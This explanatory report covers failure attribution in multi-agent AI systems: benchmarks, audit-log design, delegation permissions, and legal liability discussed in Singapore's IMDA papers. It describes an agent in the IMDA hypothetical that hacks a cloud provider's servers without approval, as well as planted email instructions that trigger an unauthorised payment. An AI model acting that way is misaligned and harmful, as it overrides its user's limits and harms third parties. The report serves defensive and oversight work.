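Under Who&When's rule, the researcher is at fault, because step 2 was the first mistake and correcting it would have produced the right time. Correcting step 4 would also have saved the run, but step 4 came later. Under TraceElephant's rule, the verifier is at fault. The run was still recoverable after step 2, because the verifier was supposed to open the timetable, and it became unrecoverable at step 4. Without a verifier, the researcher would be at fault under both rules.

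Both answers are useful to a developer. The researcher's mistake explains where the wrong time came from, and the verifier's explains why other wrong times will get through. But under TraceElephant's rule, adding a verifier moves the blame away from the researcher even if the researcher behaves as before. A count of failures by agent therefore depends partly on how many checkers the builder installed.

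In some runs, no single correction would have prevented the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces an attribution method that, in these cases, selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one Who&When log, agents had to find the character missing from a program in the language Unlambda. A web agent returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked, and an assistant made up a solution from them. The method selects the assistant's step, because correcting either earlier step would have helped but not prevented the failure.

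This variant needs a way to measure partial success. A model simulates the corrected run, and the method then compares the simulated answer with the right one by text similarity. In the Unlambda case, the right answer was a backtick and the system answered "k", so it's hard to say what a partly corrected answer would look like.

### The first results on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, produced 126 of the logs. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a supervisor system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Most of the tasks are questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

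In the original tests, the best result was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The step result is close to chance, since Jin and colleagues hit the labelled step in 16% of the Captain-Agent logs and 6% of the longer Magentic-One logs by picking at random. Wang and colleagues report that the early methods did much worse on longer logs, finding the step in about 15% of logs with ten steps and in almost none with close to a hundred.

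A method must match the labelled step exactly, but what counts as a step depends partly on how the log is divided. The Magentic-One logs average about 52 steps by Wang and colleagues' count but only 29 model calls by TraceElephant's. Who&When counts the orchestrator's reasoning and its choice of the next agent as separate steps, so a method could identify the right decision and still score zero.

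The logs also contained what each agent wrote but not everything it had read, such as its full prompt or the tool results in its context. In the ferry example, an output-only log would show that the researcher reported 18:40, but it might not show whether the researcher opened the wrong timetable or the ferry company's website listed weekday times under a Sunday heading. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

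### What full inputs and reruns add

TraceElephant has 220 failed runs: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The SWE-Agent labels refer to parts of the program, such as planning or tool use, rather than to separate agents. A small program placed between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply. The researchers also kept the agents' prompts, the tool results and each system's code.

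They then gave an investigating model different amounts of this material. The model could look through the outputs and open any step for detail.

| What the investigating model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All of these | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

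The full record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a 76% relative increase, and agent accuracy by 12 points. Inputs alone added 6 points to step accuracy and the description alone added 2, so combining them added more than the sum of their separate gains. A likely reason is that an investigator can recognise a mistake only by knowing both what the agent saw, from the inputs, and what it was supposed to do, from the description.

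These results come from GPT-4o, an old model, and the investigator had the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. A company investigating a live failure will often lack the right answer, at least until someone works out what the system should have done.

For the reruns, the investigating model named up to three suspect steps. The software replayed the run up to each one, changed the request so the agent would avoid the suspected mistake, and monitored the next three steps. The three-point gain in step accuracy amounts to about seven runs out of 220.

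Three steps can show whether a correction helps locally, but not whether it would have made the run succeed. The researchers stopped after three steps because many failures came from flaws in a system's design, and a corrected run might well fail later anyway. Who&When's definition assumes that correcting some step would have led to success, which may not be true in a badly designed system.

### How far the experts agree

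Three annotators first labelled TraceElephant separately. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were.

The experts whom In and colleagues hired didn't have to agree and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how to do the task. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

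From this, In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by counting only one answer as correct. They ranked each log's steps by how many experts had marked them, then scored the models' rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best single model on both sets of logs. It scored 0.44 on Magentic-One logs, compared with 0.13 for random ranking, and 0.79 on Captain-Agent logs, compared with 0.31.

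So models can find steps that experts consider faulty, but 0.44 is a modest score, especially since this task is easier than finding the one mistake that decided the outcome. The benchmark's design explains some of the earlier failure but probably not most of it. Combining models from different families raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82, which fits the finding that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes.

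### Why early planning errors hide

In TraceElephant, planners and orchestrators caused 18–29% of failures, typically by splitting a task badly or choosing the wrong agent for it. In Magentic-One runs, the investigating model identified the step containing the decisive error in 8% of cases when it came early in the run, 19% when it came in the middle and 52% when it came late. These percentages are rough because there were only 91 Magentic-One runs, but the difference between early and late errors is large.

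Accuracy stayed fairly steady in Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent wherever in the run the error occurred, so an early position alone doesn't make an error hard to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that early errors are harder to find in Magentic-One because its long cycles of exploring and replanning delay the visible consequences.

Suppose a user asks which of two cities had more rain last year, and the orchestrator tells a worker to find the totals for the past twelve months. The worker finds the right figures for that period, and another worker compares them correctly. An investigator who checks whether each worker followed its instructions will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the orchestrator's instruction and can be found only by comparing that instruction with the user's question. Anthropic's vague brief about the semiconductor shortage misdirected its workers in the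 same way.

Replanning makes the origin of an early error even harder to find. If the orchestrator revises its plan three times without checking the period, the log contains four plans with the same fault, and the last of them appears closest to the wrong answer in the log. A late error is often easier to see. If a browsing agent reports 34 millimetres from a page that gives 43, the record of that one step shows the contradiction.

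Decisive errors in Magentic-One were also concentrated in the early steps, where the investigating model did worst.

### Newer methods and current models

One response, in Liao, Zhai and colleagues' *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is to start at the wrong final answer and trace back to the earlier steps that supplied its information. A model then reads those steps forwards and notes where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. This produces at most four candidate causes, and the model judges whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure.

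With GPT-4o and without being given the right answer, this method identified the correct step in 50.0% of the Captain-Agent logs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs. It identified the correct agent in 66.7% and 74.1%, respectively. The search for loops mattered most on the Captain-Agent logs, where removing it lowered step accuracy to 33.3%. On the Magentic-One logs, the method beat the previous best by 3.45 points, or two logs out of 58.

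Other researchers train specialised models. *AgenTracer* creates labelled failures by replaying runs with corrections and by inserting faults, then trains a lightweight model on them. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Jin and colleagues feed the log to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and train a small network to rank the steps from the model's internal activations.

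Labels for such training take a lot of work to produce, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to avoid them by learning from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step.

Recent general-purpose models do about as well as these methods when simply asked to find the fault. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models in October for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table gives step accuracy on Who&When.

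| Study | Model and method | Captain-Agent logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, dependency graph and simulated corrections | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o, tracing back from the failure | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B with a trained ranker | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, plain request | 52.4% | 35.7% |
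| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, plain request | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, plain request | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because Wang and colleagues, unlike Liao and colleagues, gave their method the right answer to each task. Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 63 Captain-Agent logs and 28 Magentic-One logs, so the two Claude models differ by only one log on Magentic-One. Still, step accuracy has risen from near chance to about half on short logs and over a third on long ones. Opus 5 also named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One logs.

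In Zheng and colleagues' results on the long logs, the best small open model found the faulty step in 10.7% of logs, and the worst commercial model found it in 25.0%. This suggests a clear gap, though they conclude that commercial models are only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

Their main finding is that a simple classifier trained on the activations of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step in 47.6% of the Captain-Agent logs, while the best prompt got it from the same model in only 14.3%. The researchers infer that the model's activations contain the information but its answers don't reflect it. Some of the gap may come from the training, however, because the classifier learned from labelled Who&When logs and the prompted model did not.

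Neither October study reports how well the strongest of these models do when given TraceElephant's full inputs. The ranker that Jin and colleagues trained found the step in 35.7% of TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs and 27.0% of its Magentic-One runs. *ASCon* (2026), which combines information about each agent with information about each step, came second with 31.0% and 25.9%.

Scores are much higher on artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so the starting point of each of its 12,326 failures is known. Jin and colleagues' ranker, trained on other runs from the same collection, found the faulty step in 91.4% of test runs. But random guessing scored 25.7% there, and GPT-5.6 Luna, without that training, reached 63.6%, double its best score on Who&When. These failures are easier to trace, and a ranker trained on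 them may partly learn what inserted errors look like.

A shortlist may be more useful to an engineer than a single answer. In TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, Jin and colleagues' ranker put the labelled step among its top five in 78.0% of cases, and a person could check five steps much faster than a whole log. Wang and colleagues warn against using their method as an automated judge of accountability, and that warning seems right for all of these tools. Engineers can use a method that misses the step in about half of short logs to decide where to look, but a person should confirm the finding before anyone acts on it.

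### The assumption that one agent acts at a time

Who&When and TraceElephant both treat a run as a numbered sequence in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Liao and colleagues and In and colleagues make the same assumption. It suits pipelines, peers that pass control to one another, and Magentic-One. It is less suited to a supervisor that starts several workers at once, like Anthropic's Research system, so the results on Magentic-One may not carry over to such a system.

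In a fan-out, the assumption can affect which agent is blamed. Suppose a legal worker and a cost worker each make a mistake that would ruin a report on a supplier. Correcting either mistake leaves the other in place, so neither is a decisive error under Who&When's formula, and t* doesn't exist. Under TraceElephant's rule, the decisive error is whichever mistake came first, because it made failure inevitable, assuming that no later agent had the job of checking. A slow internet connection could therefore change which worker is blamed, even though the workers never had any contact.

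The definition could be repaired by looking for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would make the run succeed. For the supplier report, that set contains both mistakes. If three workers all vote for the same wrong answer, correcting any two of the votes is enough, so the investigator gets three equally good sets instead of one culprit. The search also grows quickly, because a 30-step run has 435 possible pairs.

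In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that the usual formulation could extend to several agents, steps or causal chains, but that most methods still assume one cause and one effect. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) partly relaxes this assumption. It represents a run as a tree of calls, so parallel branches need no artificial order, and when a failure has several causes, it ranks candidates without assuming that only one is responsible. A tree suits a fan-out better than a swarm, because in a swarm two agents may both influence a third.

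Swarms with a shared workspace remain the hardest case. Some of their failures may have no decisive step, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. Even when one exists, putting simultaneous actions into a numbered list can make it look as though one agent responded to another whose work it had never seen. To apply the counterfactual test to the AI Village's contact list, an investigator would first need to know what each agent had read before it acted.

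## What a record must contain to show who did what

An investigator can use only what the system saved, and builders decide what to save before the first run, usually without knowing which failure they will have to explain. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, tries to specify what a record must contain for someone to judge an agent's actions afterwards.

### Five questions about one email

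In Nian and colleagues' main example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. Nian and colleagues list five questions an auditor would have to answer, and call the corresponding system properties the dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measure |
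|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary details kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record, including retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the system follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to a principal |
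| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Level of protection, from none to digital signatures |

A log can look complete but omit information an auditor needs. If it lists all ten of an agent's database queries but records only two of the five details needed to reconstruct each one, it covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the detail. Similarly, if a policy check blocked the agent's first draft and a person approved a reworded version, an auditor who sees only the query and the sent email in the log can't tell whether the agent got around the check.

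An auditor who checks a log against a rule can reach one of three results: complied, violated or undecidable. If a company requires approval before any external email but the log has no field for approvals, the result is undecidable, however many events the log contains. One missing field can make every rule that depends on it undecidable. Nian and colleagues deal only with rules that software can check, so their scheme does not cover an instruction not to reveal anything that could identify a customer.

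They also leave each company to decide how high its log should score on each measure.

### Before, during and after a run

Nian and colleagues divide the mechanisms that support an audit into three classes: detect, enforce and recover. Detection means scanning code and settings for gaps before anyone uses the system. A scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

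This evidence is indirect because the scan looked for security flaws and didn't measure what the projects logged. The figure of 617 also includes unconfirmed findings. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and a later version of the scanner classified 615 of its 680 initial findings in OpenClaw as likely false positives.

Software placed between the model and its tools enforces rules during the run. It checks each action before it runs, blocks it or asks a person if necessary, and records the decision. One such tool, Aegis, blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. But Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so it leaves out much of what an investigator of a multi-agent system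 needs.

Recovery means reconstructing events from whatever evidence is left, which may be only the final text. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key that slightly changes its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can test which one fits each passage. With four to six agents, the method matched 81.8–86.7% of tokens to the right agent. On Who&When logs without agent names, it identified the agent at fault in only 21.5–24.5% of cases, though other methods did so in at most 4.2%.

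The builder has to add the keys before the run, so this is another way of keeping a record. It can show who wrote a passage but not whether anyone approved it.

*Auditable Agents* and all three tools come from the same research team. The paper acknowledges that the team hasn't yet used the tools together to audit one system from start to finish. The evidence shows that the individual tools are practical more than it shows that they work together.

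### What existing logs leave out

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five rules to recorded runs from security benchmarks. Each rule required approval before one kind of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The logs from one benchmark, AgentDojo, contained no approvals, so the software flagged every risky action it recognised. It flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in the banking tasks.

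The logs had no timestamps either, so the software couldn't have checked whether an approval was less than a day old. Company logs may be better, since a benchmark with no human approver has no approvals to record.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) addresses a gap in ordinary traces, which record prompts and tool calls but not the transfer of information between an agent's context, its history and its long-term memory. Each transfer can bring in unchecked text, lose a condition or restore an old state incompletely. The paper identifies eight such transfers and specifies what the harness should record at each.

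| Transfer | What to record |
|---|---|
| Observation: the agent reads something | Its source, how far to trust it, how sensitive it is, and which tool call fetched it |
| Context assembly: the harness builds the prompt | Which rule files, tool descriptions and memories went in |
| Compaction: a summary replaces older text | Which names and user constraints it kept or dropped, and where the full text is |
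| Memory write | Who wrote the memory, from what source, and whether anything verified it |
| Consolidation: several memories become one | The original memories, how much authority they had, and which entries are out of date |
| Action | The tool and its inputs, the time, the approval, and how many times the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback: the system returns to an earlier state | Which saved files, history and memory it restored, and which effects it couldn't undo |
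| Delegation | The task, inputs and permissions passed on, and the result that came back |

The count of approvals matters because an agent that retries a task after a crash can use the same approval twice.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 scripted runs, half of them with a planted fault.

| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Right step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing format (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
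| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All eight transfers | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The 98.3% isn't comparable with the results on Who&When, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves and their record has fields for those kinds of fault. The effect of removing fields is more useful. The share of faults traced to the right step fell to 48.3% without the fields that link each output to its inputs, and to 65.0% without the approvals and the identifiers of saved states.

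Those links are useful only if an attacker can't forge them. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line of text could defeat a simple check on where information came from in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by taking the source from the tool call that fetched the information and ignoring any origin stated in the text.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

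Someone with access to the log could still alter it after a failure. Hash chaining makes this harder. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and any change to the data changes the code. In a hash-chained log, each record's hash also depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose someone edits record 41 to add an approval that nobody gave. The record's hash no longer matches the copy in record 42. To hide the edit, the person would have to recompute the hash of every later record.

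In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions to test whether a hash chain would expose the changes. A plain chain exposed nine of them. It missed the edit to the final record because no later record contained that record's hash. Sealing the records in batches, with a separate hash for each batch, exposed that edit too.

An operator who controls the whole log could rebuild the entire hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that this is detectable only if someone has stored a recent hash elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues store theirs on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think this is worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper, and consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

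A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that must save a record before it lets an action run, so every action that passes through its controls has a record. An action that bypasses the controls still goes unrecorded. Hashing also can't make a record true. If an attacker takes over the machine and writes a false approval, the chain will protect that approval from later changes.

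### Whose authority the agent was using

Even an accurate log of an agent's actions may not identify the person responsible for them. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for each running agent, since the model's name can't distinguish five identical workers. The company then links each identity to a named owner, who oversees the agent's setup and behavior.

The record also needs to name the principal for each task, who might not be the agent's owner. For example, any employee might ask a payroll agent for a payslip, but the head of payroll owns the agent.

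Reid and colleagues also advise against letting agents use shared accounts or their principals' logins. If an agent borrows an employee's login to make a payment, the bank's log will show that the employee paid. An investigator who has only that log could blame the wrong person.

The rule that a worker gets only the permissions its task requires applies at every handoff in a chain. If P₀ is the authority the user granted for the task and Pₙ is what the nth agent in the chain may do, then

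Pₙ ⊆ Pₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ P₀

where ⊆ means "no wider than". Without this limit, an agent can become a confused deputy, which uses its own permissions to carry out a request that nobody with the right authority made. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a simple case. A user with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, supplies it.

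In a multi-agent system, a request may not come from a user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email asks for a payment. The coordinator passes this request to a finance agent but doesn't mention that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm which agent called it, but not that the request came from an email.

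Common software does little to prevent this by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limited what an agent could delegate. A fourth system, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, had some relevant protections but didn't narrow permissions at each handoff. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, and they ran only LangGraph, relying on code or documentation for the others. They note that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

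In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked worker could perform all of them with the supervisor's full credential, but an average of 1.5 with narrowed permissions. The size of the gap depends on the number of actions in the simulation, but a narrowed credential limits the worker to its task in a system of any size.

Narrow permissions can't prevent every misuse. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a control which ignores the content and amount of data can't stop an agent from leaking information through a channel it is allowed to use. For example, an agent with permission to email a client can put another client's details in the message, and preventing that requires checking the email's contents.

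### One handoff, field by field

Suppose the company with the invoice system now narrows permissions properly. This hypothetical record covers the handoff from the coordinator to the finance agent.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Run 2071, record 42, started by record 41 | Which step led to the handoff |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14:06 | The order of events, and whether a permission was still valid |
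| Sender | Coordinator, instance C-3 | Which running agent delegated the task |
| Receiver | Finance agent, instance F-8, with its model and prompt versions | Which agent took the task, and how to reproduce its set-up |
| Principal | The accounts assistant who started the run | On whose authority the agents were acting |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable | Who answers for the finance agent |
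| Task, word for word | "List the supplier, amount and due date of each unpaid invoice" | Whether the instruction matched the user's request |
| Inputs | Emails 112 to 118, with a hash of each and the label "external" | What the finance agent received, and how far to trust it |
| Permissions | Read invoices until 09:30; no payments | Whether a later action went beyond its authority |
| Approval | None requested | Whether a person agreed, and to what |
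| Checks | Permissions no wider than the sender's: passed | Whether the control worked |
| Hashes | Hashes of records 41 and 42 | Whether anyone has changed the record |

The result belongs in a later record that points back to this one, because adding it to record 42 would break the chain.

If a payment leaves the company's account at 09:20, the investigator can see from the permissions field that the coordinator didn't grant permission for it. Without that field, the payment might look like part of the job. Either the finance agent used another credential or the payment service failed to check this one. The inputs field narrows the search for planted instructions to seven emails.

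Existing templates contain only some of these fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a template for calls between agents that includes identifiers for the run, the task and both agents, along with the permissions and outcome. It has no field for the principal, the inputs or an approval, so an auditor would have to find those elsewhere.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only the right record.

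Their design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because of privacy concerns and because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Without that reasoning, it can be harder to tell where a mistake such as o3's contact list began.

### What each pattern needs most

All four patterns need these fields, but each pattern has one kind of evidence that is especially costly to lose.

In a pipeline, the record must contain the input to each stage, exactly as the agent received it. Barrak could find where an answer changed by comparing saved outputs, but software between the stages may shorten or reformat an output before the next agent receives it. If a condition appears in the planner's output but not in the executor's input, neither agent dropped it. Complete inputs also made faults easier to find in TraceElephant's runs.

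The record of a supervisor system needs to contain the briefs and the full worker traces, because summaries leave out much of what the workers found. Each summary should include a reference to its trace, or an investigator with dozens of workers to check may not know which trace to open.

In a fan-out, every record and every claim in the merged result needs a branch identifier. Parallel workers write to the log at the same time, so neighbouring records may be unrelated. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a trace format with separate links for "happened before" and "caused".

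A swarm with a shared workspace needs a record of which agent read or wrote each version of each file, because agents can influence each other through the files without sending a message. Reads can far outnumber writes, but each read entry needs only the agent, file, version and time. When peers pass control to each other, it matters more to record each handoff and the reason for it.

### Storage, delay and privacy

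Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records. A company with a million such runs a day would add about half a terabyte daily, not counting the prompts and documents that the records point to. Screenshots take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers.

Most of the logging adds little delay. Shah and Kathrotia's software took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds to write a typical record, depending on the transfer. Aegis took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action, so checking a thousand actions one after another would add about eight seconds. Some checks, such as whether a summary kept all of the user's constraints, each need a model call. Waiting for a person to approve an action usually takes far longer than logging or automated checks.

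Privacy is a harder problem, because a full record of the email that disclosed customer data would contain the same data, which could then leak from the log too. Nian and colleagues recognise that detailed logs can conflict with laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but they don't resolve the conflict.

A partial solution is to encrypt the contents and store them separately from the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a different key for each event, so a company can let an auditor read three disputed events without revealing the thousands of others. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases old contents but keeps their hashes, which leaves the chain intact. An investigator could then confirm that the finance agent received email 115 but could no longer read it. The company decides how long to keep the contents, subject to any legal duty to keep logs, and once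 it erases them it can no longer explain what its agents did.

Long-term memory makes that decision harder. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a company must keep a transcript as long as any memory taken from it is in use. Otherwise, an agent could act in December on a note it saved in March, after the company has deleted the conversation the note came from.

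## Legal responsibility when agents delegate

A complete record can show which agent caused a loss and on whose authority it acted, but a court may still have to decide who pays. The victim knows whom to sue when one company runs every agent, but when an agent passes work to another company's agent, each company has its own contracts and logs, and a reason to blame the other.

### A late delivery through three companies

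Suppose company X, a seafood wholesaler, uses an agent to arrange deliveries. A restaurant orders fish for Friday evening. X's agent passes the job to the agent of Y, a freight broker, with a field that reads "deadline: Friday 18:00". Y's agent books a truck through the agent of Z, a haulier, and copies the field. The deadline is the time the goods must arrive in X's system, but the time the truck must leave in Z's. The fish arrives on Saturday, and the restaurant loses its Friday trade.

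Reid and colleagues list this kind of mismatch, which a schema alone can't catch, among the main risks when agents work across companies.

The example goes slightly beyond current practice. Reid and colleagues report that AI agents already negotiate rates for freight companies such as DHL, but the carriers on the other side are still mostly people.

### Who might be liable

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, published in May 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), examines how existing law would deal with losses like the restaurant's. It is a discussion paper on civil law, mainly Singapore's, and makes no specific policy recommendations. It summarises the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and industry members. Some work for OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could face claims over agents.

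The main text lists seven kinds of actor. A working document in the annex adds two more, the provider and the operator of the orchestration layer, which is the software that routes work between steps and agents.

| Actor | What it controls | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in safeguards | Training on incorrect data |
| Tooling provider | The tools an agent calls, and access to them | Giving agents more access than they need |
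| Platform provider | The service on which others build agents | Hosting harmful applications |
| Orchestration-layer provider | The default routing of work | Letting a run continue after a critical failure |
| Orchestration-layer operator | Daily settings, approvals and logs | Setting no threshold for human approval |
| System provider | The agent's design, prompts and tools | Designing the system badly |
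| Deployer | Where its organisation uses the agent, and with what data | Using it for an unsuitable task |
| End user | Instructions, and approvals at set points | Skipping a required check |
| Affected third party | Very little | Supplying wrong information |

One company can have several of these roles. If Y built its own booking agent, it is both system provider and deployer, and it probably operates the orchestration layer too.

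### Contract and negligence

The restaurant would probably start with its contract with X. X promised fish on Friday and didn't deliver it, so the restaurant may not need to find out which agent misread the deadline. X could then claim against Y, and Y against Z, under whatever terms they had agreed.

IMDA's working group considered contracts an effective way to allocate risk in advance. For example, if a company's agents buy goods all week and people review the purchases only at the end of the week, the company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within seven days.

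But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule known as privity. The restaurant can't rely on anything Z promised Y. Y may also have to compensate X and recover nothing from Z if Z's terms disclaim liability for its agent's mistakes. The group worried that companies with more bargaining power would pass the risk down until consumers bore most of it. Singapore already limits some disclaimers by statute, and the group wants further study of whether those limits are enough.

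Someone with no useful contract can sue for negligence, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and caused a loss that wasn't too remote. If the restaurant sued Z, a Singapore court would consider whether the harm was foreseeable, how close their relationship was and how the contracts between the companies affected any duty. It would then decide whether Z should have checked what "deadline" meant.

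Causation would be hard to establish, because either X's agent or Z's could have prevented the delay by specifying what the time referred to. Some members of the group thought courts could handle this as they handle other cases of shared blame. Others thought cases involving agents were different, because the claimant might need proprietary code or training data to prove what went wrong.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

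The group tested negligence law on a harder, hypothetical case. Alice uses a general-purpose assistant that can operate a computer. She tells it to check with her before any sensitive or high-impact action, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in an online document, but the cloud provider that stores it is down for maintenance.

The agent hacks into the provider's servers. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers later lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it labeled the hack high-impact but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

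The first difficulty is establishing a duty of care, because the assistant's seller had no relationship with the people whose documents leaked, and a duty to them could amount to a duty to everyone. The group also considered what each party could reasonably have done. The model developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal actions, and the seller could test the agent and build in approval features. The browser tool worked as intended. Alice had added a safeguard, and constantly watching the agent would be a heavy burden for an ordinary user.

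The hack may have happened even though all of them took reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail, and the cloud provider and its customers would bear their own losses.

An agent's unexpected behaviour doesn't always defeat a claim. A claim generally requires the type of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. If a trading agent causes losses by stealing from other accounts, its owner may not have foreseen the theft but should have foreseen financial losses. It is harder to argue that the seller of a booking assistant should have foreseen a hacked server.

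Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who supplies or uses one has accepted that risk. Under that argument, almost any harm could count as foreseeable, and the group recognised that a court would still need to define the type of harm.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would let victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. In one version the group considered, the model developer, system provider and deployer would share liability, and a victim could claim against any of them. They would then divide the cost according to how much each controlled. The law could make one of them pay first, so that the cloud provider could receive compensation before anyone had worked out whether the model or the assistant's design was at fault.

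Opponents in the group feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market and make users less careful. They also objected that it would treat a developer that tested its agent thoroughly like one that didn't. Supporters answered that even a careful developer had chosen to release a product it knew to be unpredictable.

The law has traditionally reserved strict liability for dangerous activities and defective products. Some members compared a misbehaving agent to the escaped water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a mine. Others didn't want to class agents in general as dangerous.

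The group discussed compromises, including covering only high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, and limiting liability to victims within one or two "hops" of the defendant. It didn't work out how to count hops, which could determine whether the restaurant in the delivery example had a claim against Z.

The European Union is extending strict liability for defective products to AI systems that reach its market after 9 December 2026, though victims will still have to show a defect. Singapore's product liability rules are much narrower and don't cover losses caused by AI.

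### Singapore's advice on human checkpoints

Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (May 2026) recommends that companies require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as changing sensitive data or making a payment. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal, and suggests letting users set their own limits.

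When the approver can't be reached, the system should block the action by default. This rule would have stopped the hack in Alice's case if software had enforced it and flagged the hack as needing approval. Alice's own safeguard was only an instruction in a prompt. Under the framework, controls in the system itself are preferable because agents can bypass or "forget" instructions.

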